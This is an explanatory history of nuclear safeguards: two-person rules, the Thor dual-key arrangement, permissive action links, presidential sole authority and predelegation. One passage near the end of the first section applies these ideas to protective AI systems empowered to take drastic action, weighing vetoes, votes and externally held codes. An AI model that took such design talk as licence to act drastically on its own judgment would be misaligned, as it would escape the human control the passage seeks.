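# Two-person rules, dual keys and permissive action links as models for shared control of catastrophic power

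## What two-person rules, dual keys and permissive action links are

Two-person rules, dual keys and permissive action links are safeguards that keep any one person, military unit or ally from using a nuclear weapon alone. A two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls, or to complete a critical step without a second qualified person. Under a dual key, two governments each hold a control, and the weapon cannot fire until both have used theirs. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock in or on a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. The United States adopted all three during the Cold War, for its own forces and for weapons it shared with allies. These safeguards may also serve as models for controlling artificial intelligence (AI) systems that could take drastic action on their own.

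### A launch crew receives an order

Minuteman, the American land-based intercontinental missile, stands in an underground silo, and two officers in a launch control center watch over ten of these missiles. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how a launch would have gone at Delta One, a Cold War control center that it now preserves. An alarm sounds and a coded message comes over the loudspeaker. The officers check that the message is genuine, take two launch keys from a locked red safe, put one into each console and strap themselves into their chairs. The straps are there in case a nuclear strike hits the center, according to *Launching Missiles*, by the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force. The commander calls out the codes of the countdown, the deputy repeats them, and both turn their keys together. Once a second signal arrives from another control center or an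 airborne command post, gas generators push open the 80-ton silo doors. All this takes less than five minutes, and the missiles reach their targets about half an hour later.

Either officer in a Minuteman crew can stop the crew from launching. Both must first open the locked box of authentication codes and accept the order as genuine, according to *Minuteman Missile*, a National Park Service history of the system. The launch switches are 12 feet apart, so neither officer can turn both keys.

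One officer cannot stop a launch. When a crew turns its keys, it sends a launch vote, and votes from any two crews launch the missiles. In *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article about today's Minuteman III, an Air Force code controller says that several control centers can override one that tries to block an authorized launch. He adds that an aircraft could launch the missiles by radio even if an enemy had compromised every crew in the missile field.

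A crew that wants to launch without an order faces much more. It needs a second crew to join in. It also needs the enable code, which higher command sends and without which the missile will not accept a launch command. (The code controller compared enabling a missile to cocking a pistol.)

The officers in the control center confirm that the order is authentic, but they don't vote on whether the country should go to war. The Department of Defense, in *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), names the president as the sole authority for employing US nuclear weapons, and the president needs no one else's consent to give the order.

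### What each safeguard divides

The two-person rule divides execution among colleagues. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook, calls it the most important part of procedural security. At least two cleared people who know the task must be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a weapon, and each must be able to recognize a wrong or unauthorized act. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) adds a duty to step in and stop such an act at once. It forbids anyone to work alone in designated "no-lone zones" and counts a violation as soon as a lone person has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if that person touches nothing. Because the rule concerns access, a team member may use a lavatory inside a no-lone zone unobserved if the lavatory gives no way to reach the weapon.

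The rules also limit who may count as the second person. Someone who controls entry to a no-lone zone cannot pair up with someone inside it, and two people who both hold only interim certification cannot form a team. The Department of Defense also keeps anyone who has seen "Sigma 14" information off two-person teams with access to a weapon. That information covers how someone might defeat the weapon's protections and set it off. The worry seems to be that a second person adds little if they are unqualified or too well placed to help with a theft.

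Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, notes that the United States enforces the rule in its missile force through regulation and by keeping the keys physically apart. Unlike the regulation, the twelve feet between the keys also works against people who don't intend to follow the rule.

Under a dual-key arrangement, two governments must each consent before a weapon is used. From 1958 to 1963 the Royal Air Force (RAF) operated American-built Thor missiles in Britain this way, according to the Nautilus Institute's *United Kingdom nuclear weapon command control and communications*. American law required the United States to keep custody of the warheads, and British politics ruled out American crews. According to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, the RAF crew could start the countdown, but the missile would not launch until a US Air Force officer serving alongside them turned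 his own key to arm the warhead. The British crew waited for an order from the prime minister, and the American officer for a separate coded order from the president. The 1958 agreement, in the treaty archive of the FCDO, Britain's foreign ministry, made launching "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments". Duncan Sandys, the defence minister, put this more strongly in the House of Commons, promising that nobody would launch the missiles without a joint positive decision (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1958).

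Thor and Minuteman both used two people and two keys, but the Thor key-holders answered to different heads of government, and either leader could prevent a launch by sending no order. Both Minuteman officers answer to one president, so their keys constrain the crew but not him. Britain also hosted American weapons without any British key. Asked about these "single-key" weapons in the House of Lords, a defence minister replied that the decision to release them lay with the US president or his constitutional successor (Hansard, 1980).

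A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that separates possession of a weapon from the ability to use it. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin quotes an account of an American inspection before PALs were introduced. On runways in Germany and Turkey, the inspectors found allied aircraft loaded with working American nuclear bombs, with foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, the sentry in Germany said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a physicist on the inspection team, told him to shoot the bomb. With a PAL in the bomb, a pilot who flew away with it would be unable to arm it. Bellovin writes that the American military resisted PALs for a long time and accepted them partly because they let commanders scatter weapons in a crisis, out of reach of a surprise attack,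 and keep control over their use.

A PAL locks the weapon itself and goes wherever the weapon goes. The Minuteman enable code locks the missile, so a thief who removed the warhead would leave that lock behind. The two are easy to confuse because both depend on codes that come from elsewhere. The Department of Defense lists missile launch codes separately from PALs, although its definition of a PAL is loose enough to cover devices that block launching as well as arming.

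### Positive control, negative control and the always/never dilemma

Officials judge these safeguards by two aims. Negative control is the assurance that nobody ever uses a nuclear weapon without authority. Positive control is the assurance that a weapon always works when the proper authority orders its use.

People don't always use these terms as defined here. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, told Parliament in 1957 that the Americans would have "negative control" over Thor, by which he meant a veto. A general whom Bellovin quotes spoke of the days before "real positive control", meaning before locks. The officers in Wiese's article use "nuclear surety" for what others call negative control, while the Department of Defense uses "surety" for safety, security and control together.

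The aims conflict, as Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in November 2017. Feaver (2017), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, calls this the always/never dilemma: weapons should always work when needed and never detonate by accident or without authorization. Deterrence depends on "always". If an adversary thinks a first strike could leave the American arsenal unusable, it has a strong reason to strike early in a crisis, so a safeguard that makes weapons fail when needed can itself cause a war. "Never" matters because one unauthorized or accidental detonation might start an escalation that nobody could stop.

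His example of the conflict is predelegation, in which a leader gives commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. Predelegation helps "always", because an enemy can no longer disarm the country by killing its leaders or cutting their communications. It harms "never", because more people can now start a nuclear war, including people confused in the middle of a battle.

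PAL codes pose a similar problem. Control weakens if many headquarters hold them, but if only a few do, an enemy who destroys those few may leave intact weapons that nobody can unlock. Bellovin quotes a specialist's view that the American system gave high priority to the survival of the force in this trade-off. The lock therefore provides less control than it appears to, because so much depends on who has the code. Feaver said that in nuclear command generally, hardware such as a PAL matters less than the rules for using it, and the rules matter less than the people who apply them. Subordinates who find a control too restrictive tend to work around it, sometimes without their superiors knowing.

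Feaver said that measures for one side of the dilemma "can" compromise the other, and "can" is the right word because some measures serve both. Requiring votes from two Minuteman crews stops one rogue crew from launching, and having other crews available stops one reluctant crew from blocking a launch. The Air Force's personnel screening also serves both sides because, as Wiese explains, it removes people who might launch without an order and people who might fail to turn their keys when ordered.

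Official rules now guard against both unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon and interference with its authorized use. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) requires weapon designs that allow timely authorized use "while precluding or delaying unauthorized nuclear explosive detonation". It also calls for guarding against "denial of authorized use", which it defines as an unauthorized act that keeps a weapon from working when the proper authority wants to use it.

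Neither the Department of Defense nor the Department of Energy promises a literal "never". The Department of Defense defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, and the Department of Energy concedes that no one can guarantee absolute assurance. The standards for accidents limit the chance of a premature detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in a credible accident. Nobody has published a comparable figure for deliberate misuse. The Department of Energy describes its surety standards as qualitative, and it keeps secret how long its use-control equipment must hold out against someone trying to defeat it. The secrecy is sensible, but outsiders therefore have to judge these safeguards mostly by their history.

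### Decision, execution and capability

A state can divide control over a weapon by dividing any of three things: the decision to use it, the execution of that decision (the acts that carry it out), and the capability to act (the physical means, including any codes).

The American Minuteman system divides execution among at least four officers, two in each of two crews, but does not divide the decision to launch. Thor divided decision, execution and capability. The British and American governments had to decide together, an RAF crew and an American officer had to act together, and Britain owned the missile while the United States kept the warhead. A PAL divides only capability. The person holding the bomb lacks the unlock code, but the PAL does not determine how many people must agree before someone sends it. The unlock code is also not an order to fire. According to Bellovin, when B-1 bombers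 stood alert, ground crews unlocked the PALs before takeoff, but the aircrew still could not use the weapons until an authorization code arrived.

These categories overlap, because people who execute a decision can refuse. Feaver told the senators that much would depend on whether officers down the chain recognized an order as legal, and on whether the people at the controls carried it out. He counted this as a protection as well as a risk. He said that a launch system with no humans in it has been possible for decades, and that every generation of strategic leaders has thought the idea foolhardy. But the Air Force has worked hard to limit the effect of a refusal, through override votes, airborne backup and screening. An extra person in the chain of execution gains a veto only if nobody else can do that person's part.

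The same choices arise for AI. Suppose a government or company builds a protective AI system, an advanced AI with the task and the means to prevent catastrophes. It might cut off a country's networks during a cyberattack, or disable a dangerous AI system that someone else is running. As in the always/never dilemma, it could do irreversible harm by acting wrongly or allow such harm by holding back. Should several such systems have to agree before any of them takes a drastic step, and is the nuclear record a good guide to the answer?

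The effect of requiring AI systems to agree depends on what they must agree about. If they worked like Minuteman crews, they would check only that an order was valid, and a valid but mistaken order would pass every check. If they worked like the two governments behind Thor, each would judge the case for itself and could veto action. A designer could also borrow from the PAL and withhold a necessary code or access until a person outside the system supplied it. Nuclear history offers plenty of evidence about dividing execution and capability, but much less about dividing a decision among several judges, as a vote among protective AI systems would. The two people in a no-lone zone also have separate minds and histories, whereas several copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake at once.

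## From civilian custody to dual keys, 1945–1963

In 1946 the United States first divided control of nuclear weapons between a civilian agency, which held the bombs, and the armed forces, which held the bombers. During the war the Army had run the whole project, and the president had little part in deciding how to use the bomb. Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 report for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the order to bomb Japan to the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff. Their directive of July 25, 1945, allowed the air forces to keep dropping bombs as more became ready. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the project, later described President Harry Truman's role as "one of noninterference".

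Truman took control on August 10, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves had reported in a memo that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. George Marshall, the chief of staff, wrote on the memo that nobody was to release the bomb over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet the same day that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Presidential control began as negative control, a way to keep generals from using the bomb. The argument that a president needs this power to act quickly came later.

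### A civilian agency holds the bombs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of the bombs to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), five civilians appointed by the president. The president could direct the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans et al., 1975), a formerly secret history for the Department of Defense, describes how a joint military unit would accept the bombs from the commission, assemble them and deliver them to the Air Force. The bombs had no locks, and anyone who possessed one could detonate it. Civilian custody prevented misuse by Air Force crews, as permissive action links (PALs) would later, by keeping the bombs out of their possession.

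The military objected that civilian custody could keep crews from using the bomb in an emergency. As the crisis over Berlin grew in 1948, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer the stockpile to the military. At a meeting on July 21, he argued that divided responsibility could cause confusion and delay if an enemy attacked, and that the people who would drop the bomb needed to know its defects and trust it. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, answered that the bomb was a unique weapon with the widest political implications. He suspected that the military also wanted answers to larger questions, such as whether the country would use the bomb at all and against what targets.

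Truman refused two days later. He had already told Forrestal that he did not intend "to have some dashing lieutenant-colonel decide" when to drop an atomic bomb. According to Forrestal's diary, Truman also cited the coming election and offered to reconsider afterwards. He had reprimanded the service chiefs that May for ignoring his instructions. His budget director, James Webb, told Lilienthal that giving the bombs to such quarrelsome and insubordinate services was a terrible prospect.

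### The president keeps the decision

The custody rules settled who held the bombs but not who would decide to use them. In September 1948 the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and military policy, considered a paper called NSC-30. It concluded that the armed forces must be ready to use atomic weapons in a war and that the president would decide whether they did. NSC-30 argued that there was no benefit in deciding in advance whether the country would use the bomb, so the council left that open. Truman said only that he would not shrink from the decision if he had to make it.

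Knight-Boyle treats NSC-30 as the first codification of sole authority. NSC-30 may have changed little in law, because officials already found the same power in the Atomic Energy Act and in the president's role as commander in chief. Its lack of a set procedure probably mattered more, since its conclusions did not require the president to consult anyone.

In April 1951 the council's staff proposed a way to fill that gap. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, would first judge whether using the bomb made military sense. The president would then hear from the secretary of state, the secretary of defense and the AEC's chairman before deciding. He would still have decided alone, so this was much weaker than a second key. The Joint Chiefs rejected it anyway, arguing that it restricted the president's authority and their own. They also objected to its suggestions about how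 they should present their advice. According to Wainstein and colleagues, the proposal apparently went no further.

According to the American record of their talk in December 1962, which Knight-Boyle quotes, President John Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister that logic gave no reason why the American president should have sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons. The only justification he offered was that "history had given him this power."

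Sole authority also left military planners unsure what kind of war to prepare for. In October 1953 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, complained that planners had to prepare for four kinds of war, large and small, with and without nuclear weapons. Later that month President Dwight Eisenhower approved a policy that let planners count on using nuclear weapons whenever this made military sense. He kept the power to release the weapons, but Wainstein and colleagues interpret the policy as, in effect, a promise to release them on request.

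### Custody passes to the armed forces

The design of early bombs let the government give up civilian custody in stages. The nuclear part was a capsule that a crew had to join to a much larger nonnuclear assembly before use. The AEC could therefore hand over the assembly and keep the capsule. In June 1950 it gave the military 90 assemblies for training. The Korean War began that month, and by the end of July the United States had 89 assemblies in Britain. The capsules stayed in the United States, and aircraft would fly them out when the bombers needed them.

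In April 1951 Truman released nine complete bombs to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, who was to act as his personal representative. By then the AEC's chairman had conceded that civilian custody was an empty concept, because the military already did so much of the work of looking after the weapons.

In September 1952 Truman approved a policy that gave the Department of Defense custody of all atomic weapons held overseas, and of as many at home as readiness required. Eisenhower sent the first capsules abroad in June 1953, to Guam and to aircraft carriers, where the United States could deploy them without asking another government. In April 1954 he allowed complete weapons in Britain and Morocco.

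The main argument for military custody was speed. In 1953 the AEC estimated that an order to transfer the stockpile would reach a storage site twelve minutes after the president acted. Roger Kyes, the deputy secretary of defense, replied that this assumed ideal conditions, and that in an emergency officials would have to reach many people at scattered places. Forrestal had made much the same case in 1948, when no other country could have launched a surprise nuclear attack. By 1953 the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and aircraft to deliver them, so a slow handover could mean losing a war.

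Wainstein and colleagues give yearly counts of the weapons that each side held. The shares below follow from their figures.

| Year | Atomic Energy Commission | Department of Defense | Military share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1948 | 56 | 0 | 0% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | under 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 38% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

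Civilian custody thus faded over about a decade, without any one decision to abolish it. James Ramey worked for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw both the AEC and the Department of Defense. In *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, he wrote in 1960 that "fictions" had grown up between the two about who had custody of what, and wondered whether the United States was now applying similar fictions to its allies.

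### Permission in advance

Once the armed forces had the weapons, they could use them without the AEC but still needed the president's authorization. Officials worried that a Soviet attack might kill him or cut him off before he could give an order. In February 1956 Eisenhower asked the National Security Council whether a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack him would not use every weapon at hand. The following month the council's *NSC 5602/1 Basic National Security Policy* (1956) provided that the president would determine any authorization "given in advance". In April Eisenhower let air defense forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory.

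Eisenhower signed a broader authorization in May 1957 and approved detailed instructions to commanders in 1959. Burr (2001) published them, with parts still secret, in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. Those with this authority included the heads of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers, and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. They could use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked the United States with nuclear weapons or launched a major assault on large American forces abroad, and there was no time or no way to reach the president. The authority lapsed as soon as they could reach him or a successor.

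The instructions for forces overseas drew no clear line between nuclear and conventional attack. If Soviet-led troops had overrun American units in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear ones. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but according to Burr he tolerated the risk because he thought Soviet leaders would not choose their own destruction.

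Eisenhower worked hard to limit this authority. In June 1958 he objected that giving such power to a local commander was "getting pretty far out". Only six or seven top commanders would read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, Eisenhower also did not want commanders to delegate the authority further, for example to the general commanding the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. These precautions depended on careful wording and trust in a few officers. PALs did not yet exist, so no lock kept a commander from exceeding his instructions.

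In January 1961, within days of taking office as Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Soviet attack and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the instructions in place. President Lyndon Johnson approved an updated version in March 1964, and Bundy summarized it for him that September.

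According to Bundy, commanders could act without consulting the president only against threatening targets high in the air or at sea, such as incoming bombers or a submarine about to launch missiles. In other cases a commander had to "make every effort" to reach the president, as far as was consistent with preserving his command. If he failed, he could respond to an attack on American forces overseas by striking the attacking forces, but not Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack. The head of the Strategic Air Command could strike Soviet territory if he was unable to reach the president after a Soviet strategic attack on the United States.

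Bundy wrote this during an election campaign in which Johnson had publicly denied that any such authority existed. He advised Johnson to make a statement, and Johnson did not correct the record. The secrecy hid the instructions from enemies and allies, but it also prevented voters and most of Congress from judging them.

By 1964 the instructions were code-named "Furtherance". (Knight-Boyle applies the name to the orders from 1957 onwards, but papers from March 1964 contain some of its first known uses.) According to notes from Johnson's briefing that month, described by Burr (2012) in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, power would pass to the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, if commanders could reach neither the president nor the vice president. The country had no vice president at the time, and by law the Speaker of the House came next. So it was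 unclear, even among the officials who approved the orders, who would be in charge if the president was gone.

Until October 1968 the orders called for a nearly automatic full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. This applied even to a conventional or accidental attack, whichever country had launched it. Johnson's advisers unanimously asked him to change this. Under the new orders commanders could limit their response and direct it at the right country, and they would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, called the old rule "dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the change the next day.

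Burr notes that the surviving papers do not define a "limited response", and that nobody outside the government knows whether President Richard Nixon kept the new orders. Later administrations gradually withdrew advance authority. According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal grant, which let the North American air defense commander use low-yield weapons, seems to have ended in 1992. She credits this partly to better warning and communications, which made commanders less likely to have to act without a president. No commander ever used the authority, and no real attack ever tested Eisenhower's confidence in their restraint.

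### Consultation with allies

While presidents were delegating authority to American commanders, allies that hosted American weapons wanted a share in the decision to use them. Britain had once had a share under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without each other's consent. The Atomic Energy Act ended that arrangement along with most other atomic cooperation.

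In December 1950 Prime Minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington after Truman had said publicly that using the bomb in Korea was under "active consideration." American bombers and bomb assemblies were already in Britain. Truman would not promise to consult Attlee, and their joint statement recorded only the president's "desire to keep the Prime Minister at all times informed" of developments that might lead to the bomb's use. The Americans seem to have gone further in private. According to Wainstein and colleagues, a 1951 White House staff study described a promise not to use the bomb from British bases without British permission.

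Britain kept asking for something firmer, and each answer left the president a way out:

- In 1952 the two governments agreed that using the British bases in an emergency would be a joint decision "in light of the circumstances prevailing at the time".
- In 1958 Robert Murphy and Patrick Dean, an American and a British official, set out procedures for reaching a joint decision. The Murphy–Dean agreement promised "every possible step" to consult before use, but again subject to circumstances.
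- In 1962 the United States and Britain told their NATO allies at Athens that they intended to consult them "if time permits".

Eisenhower's advance instructions contain the same kind of clause. A commander had to try to reach the president, and the president had to try to consult the ally, but in each case an emergency could excuse the failure. The instructions did require commanders to respect foreign governments' rights. The orders in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to comply with any applicable agreements before using nuclear weapons from friendly foreign territory. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* contains a similar reference to agreements with the host government. But if the agreement excused the president from consulting, it presumably excused the commander too.

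### Two governments, two keys

The host countries had a physical part in launching the Thor missiles in Britain and the Jupiters in Italy and Turkey. Ramey writes that for both missiles an American officer held one key, a host-country officer held the other, and both controlled the launch. On the Thor, only the American's key armed the warhead. Ramey does not say whether the two Jupiter keys also had different functions.

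The words about circumstances could decide whether London had any say over the use of American bombers in Britain, because Americans held both the aircraft and the bombs. They mattered much less for Thor, because even an American president who judged that he had no time to consult London could not have launched the missile if the RAF crew refused to turn its key.

The American half of the arrangement troubled Congress more. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbade anyone to transfer an atomic weapon to a foreign government. In 1958 defense officials had assured the Joint Committee that the United States would keep its warheads in its own custody, separate from the allied missiles or aircraft that would carry them. But Thor and Jupiter missiles already had their warheads attached, and Ramey concluded that the United States had at most joint custody. The Department of Defense officially told the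 committee about the arrangement only after the committee asked, and it kept the two-key system classified as secret even after newspapers had printed photographs of it.

The warheads were mated to save time. According to a 1960 newspaper story that Ramey quotes, officials thought that the missiles had to be ready for instant use and that arming them could cause delay. The same concern for speed had moved bombs from the AEC to the Air Force, and it was now moving them closer to allied forces.

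A legal memorandum of January 1960 in the committee's files describes a proposal to arm British fighters that would have left little separation between American weapons and the British planes carrying them. Because the weapons were sealed, the United States could no longer store the nuclear part separately. After an alert the planes could take off with the weapons, and the pilots could fire them once the American commander in Europe or a chief subordinate had confirmed that a target was hostile. If a plane came back without firing, "custody" would return to the Americans. The Department of Defense argued that this involved no transfer, or at most one that the president could order in the face of hostilities. According to the memorandum, however, an American weapon in the air under a British pilot might well count as transferred, though the case was not clear-cut.

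Committee members and their advisers then visited bases in Europe in 1960, where they met the sentry who proposed to shoot the pilot. They judged the control of such weapons inadequate and possibly illegal. The allied planes had no second key, and a lone guard had little chance of knowing whether a sudden takeoff was authorized. The committee's alarm helped bring about the PAL.

Before the lock became an option, the committee's staff had considered other remedies. The options in a November 1960 study outline ranged from separating the warheads from the aircraft and missiles again to handing nuclear weapons to individual allies. One middle option was to continue what the outline called "fictional custody". Ramey preferred a guard force drawn from all the NATO countries, alongside an American force large enough to protect the warheads.

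Officials elsewhere in Washington also struggled to learn what happened at the bases. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*, a reprint of a National Security Archive collection, describes a proposal to inspect the stockpile sites, which was refused. Phillip Farley, a State Department official, then urged a senior colleague to raise custody with General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander, when Norstad visited Washington.

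### How far the second key was a veto

The host government's veto covered only the missiles on its own soil. In 1953 the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, asked the United States to promise not to use atomic weapons from any base in the world without British agreement, and Washington refused. A host could therefore withhold its key and still face Soviet retaliation for an American strike launched from elsewhere.

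The American veto also applied to a single missile, but it depended on an American officer on a foreign base keeping control of his key. Ramey worried that the host country's forces might seize it in a military coup, so he wanted a multinational guard. An allied crew with both keys would have had a working missile with a live warhead.

Kennedy took this risk seriously during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the Jupiters in Turkey were an obvious target for Soviet retaliation. On his orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. The order makes most sense if Kennedy doubted that the American key alone would prevent an unauthorized launch. It also forbade a launch that Turkish officers and the American commander both wanted, which the two keys would not have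 stopped. The Jupiters had no PALs, so Kennedy had to rely on the commander to carry out the order.

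## Permissive action links: origin, design and installation

In June 1962, President Kennedy decided to install permissive action links (PALs) on every nuclear weapon that the United States had sent, or would send, to NATO commands. These included the Jupiter missiles, but his science adviser estimated that even the quickest program would take until June 1963 to lock them, so they did not yet have PALs when the Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962.

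### A safety switch becomes a lock

In the late 1950s Fred Iklé, an analyst at the Air Force think tank RAND, studied how a nuclear weapon might go off by accident or without authorization. In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958), he proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and adding more environmental sensors, which keep a warhead from firing unless they detect the conditions of its intended use.

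Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion* (2005) reproduces an account in which Iklé recalled, decades later, that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that sometimes a single airman had access to one. His study also recommended that two people always have charge of critical controls. RAND sent him to brief the Pentagon, where General Curtis LeMay heard of the work and, by Iklé's account, ordered action on every recommendation. LeMay may have done so for the two-person rule, but this is harder to believe of the coded locks, because the services were still arguing against them in 1961.

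The hardware came out of work on a different problem at Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that engineers the nonnuclear parts of American weapons. Designers there were fitting warheads with environmental sensing devices, switches that close only under the acceleration or air pressure of a real flight. Such a switch is no use in a nuclear demolition charge, because the charge doesn't fly. According to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by a retired Sandia engineer, his colleague Donald Wilkes had invented a switch that could be used instead. It closed only when someone outside the weapon sent it a particular series of electrical pulses.

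Two Sandia managers, Leon Smith and Donald Cotter, described the switch to Harold Agnew of Los Alamos at a routine briefing in 1960. That December Agnew went to Europe with the congressional inspectors who met the lone sentry, and he realized that the coded switch could give the United States the control that the sentry could not. In January 1961 he described a two-part prototype to Washington. A person would enter the code in the accessible part, and the part deep inside the weapon would interrupt the arming circuits until it received the right code.

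Sandia had called the device a "Prescribed Action Link", but the military services insisted on "Permissive". Stevens sees the change as a sign of the quarrel between civilian and military interests. Three secret committees studied the question for the Department of Defense in 1961 and early 1962, and some of their studies recommended relying on security measures alone, with no hardware.

According to the documents on OpEdNews, General Earl Partridge, who chaired one committee, thought the safeguards on weapons under American control were adequate but wanted steps to stop anyone seizing the weapons meant for allied forces. Secretary of State Dean Rusk advised Kennedy that Partridge had not concentrated on the security of the weapons and that the Department of Defense should look into it further.

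### What Kennedy ordered

Kennedy gave his decision in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), known as NSAM 160. He attached a paper by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, which set out what a lock might be for. Wiesner listed four aims, each technically harder than the one before:

- protecting weapons from one "psychotic" individual;
- meeting the legal and political requirement of American control;
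- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat;
- making sure that an organized group or a foreign power could not use a weapon it had seized.

Wiesner thought existing measures at least partly met the first aim. No available equipment could fully meet the last aim, because that would require a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. He left the legal and political requirement out of his review. He expected the available locks to give "probably decisive" protection against a disturbed individual, and to deter troops from using their weapons without authority in a crisis.

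The plan called for an electromechanical lock on bombs and longer-range missiles, so that the weapons would not work until someone entered a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take this lock would get a mechanical combination lock as a stopgap. For these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, crews would store a removable arming plug in a safe that could destroy its contents. The plan left out the Davy Crockett, a missile so small that Wiesner called it a particularly difficult problem.

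In answer to the objection about reliability, Wiesner reported general agreement that the lock was simple enough not to make the weapon itself less reliable. A weapon would still be useless if its number never arrived, but he considered this a matter of communications. Any level of command could hold the number, and if necessary the American custodian at the base could hold it, which would make the weapon as ready as it was without a lock. But the number would then be back on the base with the weapon, where a determined group might force the custodian to reveal it.

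The White House papers compare five programs, from the narrowest to the widest.

| Alternative | Weapons that would get locks | Estimated completion | Total cost, millions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Jupiter warheads, and bombs for allied aircraft normally on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 |
| III | All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 |
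| IV | As III, plus weapons for American forces under NATO, except those based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 |
| V | As IV, plus American weapons based in Britain and on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 |

Kennedy chose the widest alternative. Alternative III would have covered every weapon in allied hands, the weapons that had alarmed Congress, so the other $13.2 million paid for locks on weapons that American units would fire. These locks served Wiesner's third aim, since troops of any nationality might fire without orders in a battle. The choice may also have spared the allies the insult of being the only ones with locks, though Kennedy still expected political trouble and told the secretary of defense to consult the State Department.

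### Why the services resisted, and what changed their minds

According to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), the military opposed the links because officers resented the idea that the country could not trust them and feared that a lock might keep a weapon from working.

When the first PALs reached Europe, two Sandia engineers who went to help the crews met what Stevens calls "extreme resentment". There had been friction a few years earlier, when Sandia's staff nicknamed their environmental sensing devices "goof-proofers" and someone bluntly told a Sandia manager that the Air Force had no "goof-off" personnel.

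Officers' worry about reliability also had some basis, though the problems were not quite where they had expected. The batteries and chargers for the early PAL equipment developed faults, and the engineers were there partly to fix them. This supports Wiesner's distinction between the weapon and the system for unlocking it, but a dead battery in the unlocking equipment could still have kept a commander from using a sound weapon.

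The generals came to support the locks because locks gave them the freedom to disperse their weapons. This freedom mattered most near the front, where NATO planned to use short-range nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion and Soviet troops might capture them. A lock would make a captured weapon harder to fire.

Before PALs, the main safeguard against capture was to destroy the weapons. By 1961 crews had a manual for destroying weapons about to fall into enemy hands, by setting off explosive charges fastened to them or, as a last resort, by burning them. Stevens later watched troops practice this at European sites and admired their efficiency, but on reflection he worried about the plutonium that a mass demolition would scatter.

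The first locks, though, could not do all that the argument for dispersal required. Wiesner's fourth aim was to keep a captured weapon from working, and he said this would need further development. The 1962 equipment gave commanders some protection if they lost a weapon, but stopping a well-equipped enemy with plenty of time was much harder.

### Picking the lock and going around it

Someone who steals a locked weapon can try to find the code or try to make the weapon work without it, and a long code protects only against the first.

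A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, a six-digit code has a million, and a twelve-digit code has a trillion. A limit on wrong guesses matters as much as length. If a hypothetical lock disabled the weapon after five wrong guesses, a thief's chance of finding the code would be one in 2,000 with four digits and one in 200,000 with six. Without a limit, a patient thief could in principle try every value.

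Some four-digit mechanical locks allowed split knowledge, in which two people each know half of the code. This applies the two-person rule to a secret, but protects less well than two keys. A Minuteman officer with one key can't turn the other switch, but someone with half of a four-digit code has only 100 combinations left to try. Split knowledge therefore also requires a limit on guesses or another person watching.

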